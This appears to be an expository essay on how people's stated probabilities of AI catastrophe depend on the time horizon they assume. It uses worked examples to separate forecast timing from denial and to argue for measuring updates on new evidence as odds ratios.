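Suppose that Ines and Tom both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, but Ines spreads it over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 and Tom over the next 20 years. Assume that the risk is the same every year until their deadline, as long as the catastrophe has not already happened. If the chance of getting through the whole period safely is 0.9, the chance of a catastrophe in the first decade is

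1 − 0.9^(10/74) = 1.4% for Ines and

1 − 0.9^(10/20) = 5.1% for Tom.

Tom and Ines would both say "10%" about their own period, but Tom's number for the next decade is more than three times Ines's. This difference can arise without either of them avoiding anything or thinking abstractly. Someone sure that nobody can build dangerous AI before 2040 would say 0% for the next decade but could still say 10% for the century.

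Matching numbers can hide a disagreement in the same way. If Tom thinks the yearly risk will stay the same after his 20 years are up, his chance of catastrophe by 2100 is

1 − 0.9^(74/20) = 32%,

which is three times Ines's.

In the terms of construal level theory, Ines sees the catastrophe as more distant in time than Tom does. But that distance is her forecast of when it would happen, and a later date is enough by itself to lower her probability for the next ten years. The distance would be a bias only if her dates were later than the evidence supports.

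### What else a researcher would need to know

When a person states a low probability, an analyst can infer that the person considers the event unlikely within the period in the question, or at least says so. Neither the research on distance nor the research on denial justifies inferring why from the number alone.

Asking people how likely a catastrophe is by several dates, such as 2036, 2050 and 2100, would show whether they think it is unlikely or just further off. Researchers should also ask the same people how close a catastrophe feels, which Hoes and Gilardi did not do. They could then compare people who give the same probabilities but differ in how close it feels.

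To find implicatory denial, researchers would have to study what people pay attention to and talk about. They could message people at random moments to ask what is on their minds, which would be more reliable than asking how often they avoid a subject. They could also record whether people bring up AI catastrophe when it bears on a decision, and what happens when a colleague does. A high stated probability doesn't by itself show implicatory denial, since Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and works on reducing it.

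People's plans are easy to misread as denial. If Tom is right that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next 20 years, there is still a 90% chance that it won't happen, so he should probably keep paying into his pension. It would be more revealing if a charity's trustees all privately put the risk at 10% and then wrote a ten-year strategy on AI policy that never mentioned it.

People's responses to new evidence would help separate the remaining explanations. Someone in literal denial should criticize evidence that the risk is high but accept equally weak evidence that it is low. Someone in implicatory denial might raise their stated probability and change nothing else. If a vivid story with no new information raises the probability someone states, their earlier answer depended partly on how they pictured the event.

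Researchers would have to measure these changes as ratios of odds, because percentage points can mislead. Suppose Dana and Piotr both see a test result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should double their odds, which raises Piotr's probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 18% and Dana's from 0.1% to about 0.2%. They have responded equally, but a researcher who looked only at percentage points would think Dana had ignored the evidence.
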